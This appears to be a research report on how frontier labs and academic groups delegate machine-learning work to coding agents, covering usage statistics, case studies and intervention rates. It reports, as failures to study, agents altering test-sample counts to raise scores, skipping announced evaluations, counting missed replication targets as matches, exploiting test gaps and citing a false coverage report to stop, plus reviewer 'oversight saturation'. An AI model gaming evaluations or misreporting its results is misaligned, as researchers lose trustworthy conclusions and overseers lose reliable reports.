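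Low stakes are a less reliable reason to delegate in research than in ordinary software. Nobody has to maintain throwaway research code, so it matters little if Claude's code is messy, but a bug in a script used for one afternoon could still leave the team with a wrong conclusion for years. If the script that cleans the papers in the data experiment silently deletes every equation, for example, the team may conclude that research papers don't help a model learn science, and drop the idea.

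### What they kept in 2025

Anthropic's staff consistently kept high-level and strategic thinking for themselves, as well as design decisions that needed organisational context or "taste". One engineer kept the thinking and design and delegated everything else they could, "from new feature development to debugging".

Researchers may keep a task because the agent lacks context or because they don't trust its taste, and one reason may last longer than the other. For example, a researcher might choose the benchmark herself because the agent has no record that the team stopped trusting one of the options last month. Adding that to a file the agent reads would solve the problem. Notes won't help much if she thinks the agent is bad at judging benchmarks. The interviews don't show how much work researchers kept for each reason.

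Researchers kept important decisions, but they also kept some small, easy chores, such as ten-minute jobs, that weren't worth explaining to an agent.

Many interviewees expected to change which tasks they delegate and described how they already had. They started with simple questions and gave Claude harder tasks as they came to trust it. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. That employee had once asked Claude to write SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not Python, which they did.

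### Who decides what to do, and who decides how

The interviews record what people believe they delegate. Anthropic analyzed transcripts of about 400,000 sessions, from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, to try to find out what people delegate in practice. This analysis is the best attempt so far to measure decisions directly.

On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions, though these shares depend on how the classifier sorted the decisions in each session. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution covered which files to change, what code to write, and which programming language and commands to use.

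In the data experiment, choosing to test research papers and deciding how large an improvement would be worthwhile are planning decisions, while choosing a software library to extract the text is an execution decision. On average, researchers made 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions.

Anthropic sums this up as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. This fairly describes the averages but leaves out the 30% of planning decisions that Claude made. Planning includes deciding what counts as done, so in some sessions Claude decided when its own work was good enough.

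The method also gives every decision the same weight. The classifier would probably count halving the batch size in the data experiment as one execution decision, though it may be the most important decision of the session. How an experiment is run determines what its result means, whereas how ordinary software does its job often matters less than whether it works. Researchers who let an agent make 80% of the execution decisions may therefore be handing over more of the research than it seems.

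It can also be unclear whom to credit, such as when Claude proposes an approach and the user types "yes". Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions, which is a low standard. It also says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answers. The 70% and 20% are best read as rough proportions, though moderate errors wouldn't reverse such a large gap.

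People who left more of the planning to Claude also let it do more between prompts. Claude took about sixteen actions per prompt when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions.

Claude took about five actions per prompt in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about twelve where the user seemed to be an expert. The difference was smaller but remained when Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. This is some evidence against the idea that people mainly delegate what they can't do themselves. Experts can say precisely what they want and what to check, so the agent can do more before it needs another instruction.

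Most of these users were not AI researchers. Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance; arts, design and media; management; and the life, physical and social sciences. Machine-learning researchers would mostly fall into the first group, but the published figures don't separate them from others in it, such as web developers.

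The analysis also left out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and nobody talks to it. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. A loop like Karpathy's autoresearch could run this way, with a person making almost none of the decisions. The true shares for researchers could be higher or lower than 70% and 20%, and there is no good basis for guessing which.

### How the boundary moved from 2025 to 2026

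The growth in agents' share of Anthropic's merged code clearly shows the change in programming. The comparison is rougher for other tasks, because most of the 2025 evidence comes from Anthropic and much of the 2026 evidence comes from OpenAI, so some of the apparent change could be a difference between the two companies. OpenAI measured the growth in monitoring and technical help within its own research organisation, so a difference between companies doesn't explain that growth.

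There are fewer signs that researchers are delegating the highest-level work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

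METR's assessment supports the view that people still lead the most important work, and it comes from an outside evaluator. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, and choosing a research direction has no clear answer.

In the table below, evidence is "strong" if records from a frontier lab cover the task directly. It is "moderate" if it is direct but limited, or if several indirect sources agree. It is "weak" if it rests on a few interviews, a company's general statement or data from users who mostly aren't researchers.

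| Task | Position in 2026 | Evidence | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Mostly delegated | Strong for merged code, moderate for experiment code | From about half of merged code at Anthropic to over 80% |
| Debugging | Mostly delegated | Moderate | Already the most common daily use in 2025; now a smaller share of sessions among general users |
| Technical help with infrastructure | Mostly delegated | Moderate | Agent use rose while requests to colleagues fell |
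| Monitoring runs | Shared | Moderate for growing use, weak for who handles serious problems | Notable growth from January to August 2026 |
| Planning how code will work | Shared | Moderate for 2025, weak for 2026 | Rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of use during 2025; no matching later figure |
| Analysing data and drawing charts | Shared | Weak | Analysis and writing together doubled among general users |
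| Writing up results | Shared | Weak | As for analysis |
| Choosing what an experiment compares | Mostly kept | Weak | Unclear |
| Judging which results to pursue | Mostly kept | Weak | No clear change |
| Setting priorities, scaling up and pausing | Mostly kept | Moderate | Little visible change |
| Jobs of a few minutes | Often kept in 2025 | Weak | Unknown |

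## How do academic machine-learning groups use coding agents?

Academics who describe their use of coding agents mostly divide the work as the frontier labs do, with a person choosing the question and an agent writing the code. They differ in how much of the experimental design they hand over and in how they check the results. The evidence is thinner than it is for the companies. No university seems to have published anything like OpenAI's token counts, so most of the evidence comes from papers and blog posts by people who like the tools.

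The fullest account is *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), which describes a way of working that Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues developed over about a year and a half at the Zuse Institute Berlin and the Technical University of Berlin.

### Five levels of AI involvement

Zimmer and colleagues number their levels from 0 to 4. At Level 0, a researcher uses no AI, which Zimmer and colleagues consider perfectly appropriate and still the most common way to do research. Level 1 covers chatbots, and Level 2 covers autocomplete and similar tools. At Level 3, a coding agent does one task at a time, and the researcher reviews each result before assigning the next. At Level 4, the researcher agrees on a plan with the agent, which then works through many experiments over hours or days without waiting for approval.

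Levels 3 and 4 use the same coding agents and differ mainly in who picks the next experiment. In the data experiment described earlier, a researcher at Level 3 would see the two-point gain and decide whether to ask for repeat runs. At Level 4, the agent would make that decision within the limits of the plan.

To start a Level 4 project, the researcher supplies a question, a way to judge answers, software, data, processors and any earlier work, including failed attempts. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan for approval. It then repeatedly plans, implements, evaluates and records experiments. It keeps a running report and a to-do list, and rereads both whenever its context window resets. The researcher inspects the report from time to time and changes the priorities. A known weakness is that the agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan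 is vague.

### Ten rules for the agent

The agent also works under ten standing rules, which Zimmer and colleagues call commandments and wrote in response to failures.

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Keep promises | The agent announced a full evaluation, then skipped it |
| Never manipulate the evaluation | It changed the number of test samples to "speed up evaluation", which also improved its score |
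| Never fabricate citations | Language models produce plausible but wrong references |
| Finish all work that needs no human input before reporting | It kept stopping to ask whether it should continue |
| Make a method work before moving on | It ran out of memory and concluded that the method "doesn't scale" |
| Change one variable per experiment | It combined a successful change with a new idea |
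| Evaluate in stages, from a quick check to the full test | Full tests after every small edit waste time, and tiny trials can make good ideas look bad |
| Work out the best possible result first | It reported small gains as successes without knowing how much was possible |
| Record everything, including failures | It lost results when its context window filled up |
| Verify before claiming | It derived a plausible formula that contained an error |

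Most of the rules are specific enough for a person to check. Zimmer and colleagues found that models follow literal instructions but reliably ignore unstated expectations, so "change exactly one variable" is a better rule than "be rigorous". The rules would also forbid the agent from halving the batch size to save memory, as it does in the data experiment. An additional set of rules for compute-heavy projects lists other ways to reduce memory use, which the agent must try before it reports that a method is too large to run.

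It is hard to say how much the rules help. Zimmer and colleagues report that the agent behaved better after they added some of the rules, but they didn't run the same projects with and without them. The rules are only text in the agent's instructions, and the agent doesn't always follow them. In one case study, it left a set of experiments unfinished because another setting looked more promising.

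### What the researchers specified and what the agent found

Three of the paper's six case studies are about language models. In one, the researchers had been trying to improve pruning, which means setting some of a model's weights to zero to save memory and computation. Their method for choosing which weights to remove sometimes failed catastrophically. They gave the agent their code and derivation and asked it to find out why the method failed, fix or replace it, and beat existing methods with 60% of the weights removed.

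The agent found a mathematical flaw that it couldn't repair. While investigating, it noticed that pruning weakened some rows of a weight matrix far more than others, and proposed rescaling the surviving weights to restore the balance. The rescaling took ten lines of code and reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 18–50% across five model sizes. It achieved 92% of the improvement from a full least-squares correction.

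The agent changed the direction of the research. The researchers had wanted a better way to choose which weights to remove, but ended up with a way to repair the model after removing them. They had allowed this by asking the agent to fix or replace the method, and they had chosen the measure of success.

Another project began with an open question about optimisers, the procedures that update a model's weights during training. The usual choice, AdamW, stores two extra numbers per weight, while a newer optimiser called Muon stores one. The researchers asked whether the memory Muon saves could be used to train better models. The agent worked for over 20 hours without human intervention and ran more than 40 experiments on a model with 124 million parameters. With the agent's best version of the optimiser, the model's perplexity was about 5% lower than with Muon and about 8% lower than with AdamW.

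About two of those five percentage points came from weight decay, a standard technique that the reference code had left out of Muon. The rest came from rescaling a quantity before Muon's main step. The agent also found a version that reached 4.8% without the spare memory, so the extra memory barely helped. It then found several recent papers with similar ideas and implemented two of them for comparison. Zimmer and colleagues don't claim that the result is new, and they tested it on only one architecture and one dataset.

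The question about quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits, was better defined. A widely used method, GPTQ, processes each weight matrix column by column, and the researchers asked whether a better order exists and how the effect varies between models. The agent compared seven orderings and tested its findings on five model families. A good ordering reduced perplexity by 74% on Llama-3.1-8B but by only 0.1% on Gemma-2-9B, a range that could not be predicted from the 20% reduction on a small Qwen model. The agent made the comparison thoroughly, but it might have missed this variation, which was the main finding, if the researchers had not asked for several model families.

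The other three case studies are mathematical:

- The agent proved a limit on how fast an optimisation algorithm called Frank–Wolfe can converge on a family of constraint sets described by a number *p*. The proof works when *p* is at least 3 and leaves the range between 2 and 3 open. The researchers had suggested building on either of two earlier proofs, and the agent tried one without success before it succeeded with the other.
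- The agent derived and proved a new way for a solver called Boscia to rule out candidate solutions. Its own checks caught an inequality that it had written backwards. The method reduced the search by up to 18.9%, but made no difference on most test problems.
- The agent rebuilt a published method for studying power networks, then adapted it to search for extreme cases. It found a network with 192 feasible operating states, where random sampling of 1.4 million settings had found at most 120.

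In all six projects the researchers set the question, and the agent wrote the code and did the first round of checking. But in the optimiser project the agent also chose most of the individual comparisons. The frontier-lab evidence suggests that researchers mostly keep that choice, whereas at Level 4 these academics left much of it to the agent. Zimmer and colleagues describe the projects' results as records of progress, not finished papers, and insist that a person must still review them rigorously. They don't report how many hours this took or how many other projects failed, so the case studies can't establish a success rate.

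### Replicating papers with known results

An agent's work is easier to check on a task with a known answer, such as replicating a published paper. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) tested Codex with the model GPT-5.4 on four papers from scientific machine learning, which applies machine learning to problems such as solving or discovering the equations of a physical system. The agent attempted each paper three times, starting from scratch each time. Hans and Bilionis gave it the paper's source files and any available data, but didn't allow it to use the original code.

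The agent first listed the paper's claims as targets and recorded the criteria for matching each one. It then rebuilt the method, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's. Automatic checks looked for signs of copied figures or skipped steps, and a run was complete only when every target had passed. If the agent stopped early, it received a queued prompt to reopen the project and continue.

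All twelve runs finished, each taking between 1.2 and 13 hours. The agent matched all 158 targets, but this is less impressive because it chose both the targets and the standard for a match. Its three runs on one paper produced 8, 8 and 25 targets. On another paper, it required the same kind of evidence across runs for only 5 of 11 claims.

Hans and Bilionis therefore separately compared claims with a numerical answer, using thresholds that the agent couldn't change. Of 39 results, 37 fell within the thresholds. The agent had counted both misses as matches. One had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and the other 16.4% against a limit of 10%. The 10% limit was generous, since the original paper reported errors below 5% on data without added noise. One of the results that passed had an error of 7.3% on that kind of data.

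Most of the results would stand even with a stricter limit, which is good evidence that groups can delegate some replications. The results don't show how well agents would do on new or obscure papers. The four papers date from 2016 to 2023, so GPT-5.4's training data may have included them or other people's code for them. Bilionis also co-wrote one of the papers. The special workflow's contribution is unknown because there was no comparison with an agent working without it.

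A known target doesn't help much if the researcher describes it badly. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), Claude Code had to beat a published result. It chose reasonable datasets and measures without guidance, but it stopped at the first improvement, even a marginal one, because the prompt told it to stop as soon as it beat the baseline.

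### How individual academics work

Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei, who works on a university computing cluster, recommends much closer control in a guide to using Claude Code for machine-learning research. Wei's main advice is that a person should design the overall structure of the code, because Claude can navigate a messy codebase but a person can't. For research, Wei thinks two programming patterns are usually enough. A data class keeps related settings together under fixed names, and an abstract class specifies which functions every version of a component must have. In the data experiment, a data class could hold all the settings for each run, making it easy to see whether anything besides the data had changed. Wei also prefers the version of Claude Code that shows each suggested edit next to the old code.

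Rizvi-Martel, an early-career researcher, specifies experiments in detail but sometimes doesn't look at the code at all (*Agentic Coding*, 2026). One example is training a small model to copy sequences. If asked only for that, Claude will write code that runs, but it will choose details such as how the model keeps track of word order, and the result "won't be my experiment." Rizvi-Martel instead specifies the model's size and design, the part of the sequence that counts towards the loss, and the lengths used for training and testing. With those instructions, Claude gets it right almost every time.

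Rizvi-Martel checks results by looking at plots and data and asking Claude about anything odd, such as a model that trains too slowly. This works for errors that make a result look strange, but it is less likely to catch an error that produces the improvement the researcher hoped for.

Students in the group of David Bau, a computer science professor at Northeastern University, seem to delegate small tasks and stay in control, according to *Vibe Coding* (Bau, 2025). Bau himself went further, but on a project with lower stakes. To find out what happens when a person stops reading the code in detail, he tried it on a web page that draws fractals. The page grew from 780 lines to more than 13,600 and became much faster.

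Bau's two rules are to have the agent write automated tests and then to test the tests. With good tests, the agent could work for about 30 minutes before it needed attention, instead of five. But it was also good at finding gaps in the tests, and while debugging a false report that they covered all of the code, it repeatedly cited that report as a reason to stop. After Bau published the essay, a reader complained that the page, which Bau had tested only on a Mac, showed just a black screen on a PC. A faulty experiment is harder to notice than a broken web page because it can still produce a normal-looking chart.

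Agents also help academics with work other than experiments. Dettmers (2026), a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *use agents or be left behind* that agents should write more than 90% of code and text. Dettmers no longer writes much code and mostly uses Claude Code for blog posts, grant proposals and summaries of peer reviews. Dettmers supplies the ideas, often by talking into a microphone, then reads and edits what the agent writes.

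Dettmers also describes a failed attempt to automate his email with an agent system. He spent more than 100 hours over two months building it, then timed it against ordinary Gmail and found that Gmail was faster. The agent could sort messages and draft replies, but he still had to read and correct its output, which often took about as long as doing the job by hand.

Few academics seem to have published accounts of trying agents for research code and then cutting back. Rizvi-Martel disliked an earlier agent in GitHub Copilot because it worked too fast and made too many mistakes, but switched to Claude Code in summer 2025 and kept using it. Some of Rizvi-Martel's PhD colleagues refuse to use agents because they don't trust them. People who give up on a tool have less reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make academics look more enthusiastic than they are.

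Experience also affects how well agents work. Christopher Rackauckas runs a bot account that proposes tens to hundreds of changes a day to SciML, a collection of open-source scientific software, and many succeed. In *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*, Rackauckas (2026) describes what students send in using the same tools as bot spam. He attributes the difference to knowing the code and the subject, which fits Anthropic's finding that agents do more per prompt for expert users.

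| Account | Who set the question | Who wrote the code or text | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer and colleagues | Researchers, though the agent changed the approach in one project | Agent | Agent first, then researchers |
| Hans and Bilionis | Researchers chose the papers; the agent chose the claims | Agent | Agent and automatic checks, then a separate analysis by the researchers |
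| Wei | Researcher, who also designs the code's structure | Mostly Claude | Researcher, who can compare each edit with the old code |
| Rizvi-Martel | Rizvi-Martel, in detail | Claude | Rizvi-Martel, mainly from plots and data |
| Bau | Bau | Mostly Claude | Automated tests, plus one pass over the code by Bau |
| Dettmers | Dettmers | Mostly agents | Dettmers, by reading and editing |

### How common are coding agents in universities?

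These accounts can't show how many academics use agents, and there seems to be no large survey of academic machine learning that would. METR's survey included only 129 academics and doctoral students. The best large survey, Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), instead covers 1,260 quantitative social scientists, who answered in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using agents that often ranged from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers.

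Even 20% may be too high for social scientists in general, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude. But the question was about command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents only through general desktop apps. Machine-learning academics probably use agents more, since programming is a larger part of their work, but the survey doesn't show how much more.

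### Working without a frontier lab's resources

Dettmers says one student at Carnegie Mellon costs $150,000, presumably per year, which a professor has to raise through grants. The median OpenAI researcher's yearly use of AI would cost about the same at customer prices. Few academic groups could spend that much on agents for each researcher.

Academic groups may not need to spend much on coding agents. Zimmer and colleagues find that long sessions are often fairly cheap because the agent spends most of the time waiting for experiments to finish. A screenshot from one session shows that an agent had used about 39,000 tokens after 8 hours and 39 minutes of work. In about two hours, Dettmers set up a service that gives students access to leading models at roughly 1% of the usual price.

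Access to GPUs is probably a more serious limit. The same screenshot shows six training runs in parallel. Even if all six GPUs had been busy throughout, they would have used about 52 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what Hugging Face needs to train a single test model with a billion parameters. Some academic work needs far less. Hans and Bilionis replicated two of their four papers entirely on a laptop, though they could also use university machines with eight H100 GPUs each. But a group that can only do small training runs can't find out whether an improvement like the one to Muon holds for large models, however many experiments its agents run.

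Academics also generally have to wait for a model's public release, while people at the company that built it can use it earlier. No one seems to have publicly measured how much this delay affects research. But university groups have more freedom to switch between companies' agents, and Zimmer and colleagues designed their rules to work with Claude Code, Codex and other agents.

Academics often build their own infrastructure, whereas OpenAI's researchers can ask other teams for help. Wei wrote a script to reserve processors on the university cluster, Dettmers built similar tools for students, and Zimmer and colleagues wrote a program that sends experiments to several machines. Anthropic has published a tutorial, written with a typical academic cluster in mind, on long agent runs for well-defined tasks that need only occasional oversight. Precautions vary. Zimmer and colleagues confine the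 agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't damage the rest of the computer, while Rizvi-Martel always runs Claude Code with permission requests turned off.

The biggest difference may be that universities have to train researchers as well as produce research. Willison quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher who used to explore a new idea by putting something together himself or asking a student to run a short test. Now he can get a first answer with Claude Code and a few days of GPU time, without taking up anyone else's time. This is more convenient for him, but the student may lose a chance to learn how to run experiments. *AI Usage Policy*, one lab's guidance for its PhD students, similarly discourages them from using AI to write, because they rarely need to produce a lot of text quickly and each use delays them in becoming skilled writers.

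## How often do researchers have to step in?

The Berlin group's agent worked on its optimiser project for over 20 hours without human intervention. Researchers at the frontier labs often stay more involved. When OpenAI researchers' agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had stepped in at least once in more than half of cases. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report that agents succeed more often than they used to, and Anthropic reports that its staff also step in less. It is hard to say how much of this comes from better agents, because people also changed what they asked for and how they supervised.

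### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them from January to July 2026. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, and success rates generally rose across several of these groups. OpenAI says agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

The time a task takes a person is a rough measure of how hard it is for an agent. In the data experiment, stripping the formatting from papers in ten file formats might take a person six hours and an agent twenty minutes, with nothing to correct. Finding out why one training run did slightly worse than another might also take a person six hours, but an agent could go wrong at every step. Both are six-hour tasks, so the success rate for six-hour tasks can rise simply because researchers give agents more file cleaning.

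OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably favours work with a clear ending, such as "start both training runs", over work that may not have one, such as "work out whether the papers helped". The chart of success over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which removes the noisiest results and possibly some of the longest tasks.

The finding about interventions covers only successful tasks. Researchers may have intervened more in failed tasks, to try to rescue them, or less, because they gave up early. The finding also counts a task with one short reply the same as a task with ten corrections, since both had at least one intervention. Still, it is a useful check on OpenAI's announcement that it has built a research intern, because agents had help in more than half of the tasks of this length that they completed.

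Benchmarks suggest that agents can work more independently. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that METR tests models in an idealised setting with no human interaction. At work, a researcher who sees an agent going wrong has reason to step in before it fails.

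### Anthropic's success rates and corrections

Anthropic sorts its staff's Claude Code sessions into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems. Open-ended problems have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of them in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rate at which staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude had been falling steadily for a year, including on the most open-ended work.

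One of these problems began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. The method was open-ended, but the goal of stopping the crashes was obvious, so success on problems like this doesn't show that Claude can choose what to study.

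A Claude model judged whether each session succeeded, and it may miss some of the same mistakes the agent misses. The success rate also depends heavily on the standard used. In its separate analysis of 400,000 customer sessions, Anthropic found that users with at least intermediate expertise at least partly succeeded 91–92% of the time. The figure was 28–33% when Anthropic counted only full successes backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code.

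Anthropic's 76% isn't comparable with OpenAI's rates. Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly succeeded without needing corrections, while OpenAI counts tasks as successful even if a person intervened. If a researcher corrects one setting and then gets a valid result, OpenAI would count this as a success and Anthropic probably wouldn't. Because corrections count against success in Anthropic's measure, its rising success rate and falling correction rate partly reflect the same trend.

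Anthropic warns that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in the success rate. Staff may have learned which problems suit Claude, which would raise the rate, or started giving it harder ones, which would lower it. A 50-point rise is probably too large for these changes alone to explain.

Earlier figures from Anthropic's staff point in the same direction:

| Period | Measure | Start | End | Source |
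|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to August 2025 | Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 | Anthropic's 2025 staff study |
| February to August 2025 | Longest run of actions without human input, average per transcript | 9.8 | 21.2 | Anthropic's 2025 staff study |
| August to December 2025 | Human interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | Anthropic's autonomy study |

These rows don't form a single series. A human turn is any message from the person, including the first request, so 4.1 turns include only about three follow-ups. But the autonomy study's first figure, for the same month, is 5.4 interventions per session, so the two studies must have counted different things or sampled different sessions.

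The number of actions an agent takes in a row is also a poor measure of achievement, because reading a file counts as an action and an agent can take twenty actions without making progress. But tasks became more complex on average between February and August 2025, so easier work doesn't explain why people wrote fewer messages. Success on the hardest tasks also doubled between August and December. The fall in interventions is probably real, though its size depends on what one counts.

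### What counts as an intervention?

Researchers can step in to supply missing context, such as that the team no longer trusts a certain benchmark. They can also correct an error, change the goal after seeing early results, or do the next step themselves. Of these interventions, only correcting an error clearly counts against the agent.

Anthropic had Claude categorize 500,000 cases in which users interrupted Claude Code. The largest category, at 32%, was "missing technical context or corrections", which combines the two reasons it would be most useful to separate. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. So at least 19% of interruptions don't seem to have been about a mistake.

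*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misread the task or was going the wrong way (65%), that its approach was wrong or needlessly complicated (54%) and that it had made changes beyond the request (51%). The agent is not always at fault, since an unclear request can also cause a misunderstanding.

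People sometimes don't know what they want until they see an agent do something else. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, participants often didn't mention preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against them. A researcher might likewise not realise that she cares about reading comprehension until the agent leaves it out of the benchmarks.

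Suppose four researchers each ask an agent to run the data experiment:

- Ana asks for two training runs that differ only in their data. The agent halves the batch size in one of them to save memory, and she tells it to change it back. The agent made a mistake, and the log shows one intervention.
- Ben types "see if papers help". The agent makes papers a tenth of the mixture, which is reasonable, but he wanted half and has to say so. His vague request also leads to one intervention.
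- Carla gives full instructions, and the agent follows them. She stops it before the launch anyway, to check that the papers don't contain any of the test questions. They don't. Her log also shows one intervention, though nothing was wrong.
- Dev gives the same instructions as Ana, and the agent halves the batch size again. He doesn't notice. His log shows no interventions, and his result is the least reliable of the four.

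Real logs contain many vague requests like Ben's. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for cases where a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. Among the cases where the agent had misread the developer's intent, 44% involved a request that left out something important. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean endless scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages.

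Many users also supervise their agents carefully. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, including some that Tang and colleagues used. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the details. A model rated 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Sessions with frequent pushback can evidently still go fairly well, at least among developers who choose to publish their logs.

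How often people step in seems to depend more on who they are than on what the agent is doing. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they give agents in eleven activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. A lab's average rate of intervention could therefore change if different people start using agents, even if the agents and tasks stay the same.

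How often people step in also varies with experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. This makes the fall in interventions among Anthropic's own staff a little more convincing, since growing experience would, if anything, have raised the number.

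### Interventions the logs miss

The method used by Tang and colleagues relies on chat logs, so it can't detect when a developer discards the agent's work without saying so or fixes the code by hand. Restarts cause a similar problem, because a log might show a short abandoned session followed by a smooth one, with no interventions in either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

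An agent can also answer some requests for help in a person's place. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a team of agents that translated six programs from C to Rust. The agents asked for help 125 times. An agent standing in for the user handled 96 of these requests, and the other 29 went to the person. The person's replies included ten clarifications of the task, six corrections of agents that had gone off track and three restarts after technical problems. Without the stand-in, the person might have had to respond more than four times as often, even with equally capable agents doing the translation.

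### Supervising several agents at once

At Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that a person steps in less, because one person may run several sessions at once, as many OpenAI researchers now do with agents. At the December rate, someone supervising three sessions would intervene about ten times, compared with 5.4 times for someone with one session in August.

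A person's attention limits how many agents they can keep busy. Suppose each agent works alone for *w* minutes and then needs *a* minutes of attention. One person can keep at most

(*w* + *a*) / *a*

agents going. The interventions in the translation project took about five minutes each. If an agent needs five minutes of attention after every twenty minutes of work, the limit is five agents, and the person has no time left to think about the results. The practical limit is lower, because two agents may need help at the same moment. The value of *a* also tends to grow with the number of agents, since the person has to remember what each one was doing.

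*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Half of them were PhD research interns. Eight usually ran three sessions, often because they didn't want to sit idle while one agent worked. One participant couldn't remember what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Another said your brain gets "fried quickly" when you switch between features.

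Users most consistently missed the moments when an agent hit an error or asked for clarification, which was when it needed their help. Some periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. In machine learning, such waits could also leave expensive processors idle.

Participants tried to limit these problems by giving agents tasks that didn't touch the same files and by keeping written notes on each session. When tasks overlapped, one participant found that reconciling the agents' changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

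Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, records what each agent does and flags the ones that need attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who each worked both with and without it. With the tool, participants completed short coding tasks 63% faster, supervised about one more agent at their busiest moment and found it easier to keep track of the work. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents, though a study of only 16 people could have missed a modest improvement.

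Supervising agents can be tiring even when they save work overall. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the most demanding, with 58% giving it one of those two ratings.

### Fewer interventions, less attention

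Tired supervisors may object less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". When agents produce more than people can review, reviewers start to trust the output too readily, and repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that some users approve prompts out of habit. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, and Anthropic was using the figure to argue for a mode with fewer of them. But the figure shows that an approval is weak evidence that somebody checked.

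The share of agents' code that users keep is just as hard to interpret. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65.0% of the agents' code in sessions where agents wrote virtually all of the committed code, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. The agents may have done better work when they wrote nearly everything, or the users may have checked it less carefully.

To find out why researchers step in less often, a lab could recheck a sample of the sessions in which nobody intervened. If the work is as good as it was when people stepped in more often, the agents have probably improved. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published such a check of its researchers' sessions.

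## Which of an agent's own choices do researchers trust?

A researcher who does not step in during a session has accepted the agent's choices, but perhaps only because she did not look at them or because a mistake would matter little. When a company tests an agent's judgement, it gives a model a decision to make and scores the answer, but nobody has to rely on that answer. A good score is a reason to trust an agent, but researchers show that they trust it by acting on its work, for example by dropping an idea because the agent's experiment failed.

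Companies have published many more scores than examples of researchers acting on an agent's judgement. The limited evidence suggests that trust depends more on how easily someone can check the result than on how difficult the choice is. Agents choose fairly freely how to reach a fixed goal, and they have designed experiments for a few well-defined problems, but people still choose nearly all of the problems.

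### Choices inside a fixed goal

The narrowest choices are about how to reach a target that someone else has set. Anthropic's speed test, in which a model has to make training code run faster, involves only these choices. The model decides what to rewrite, times the new version and tries again. The average speedup rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in under a year.

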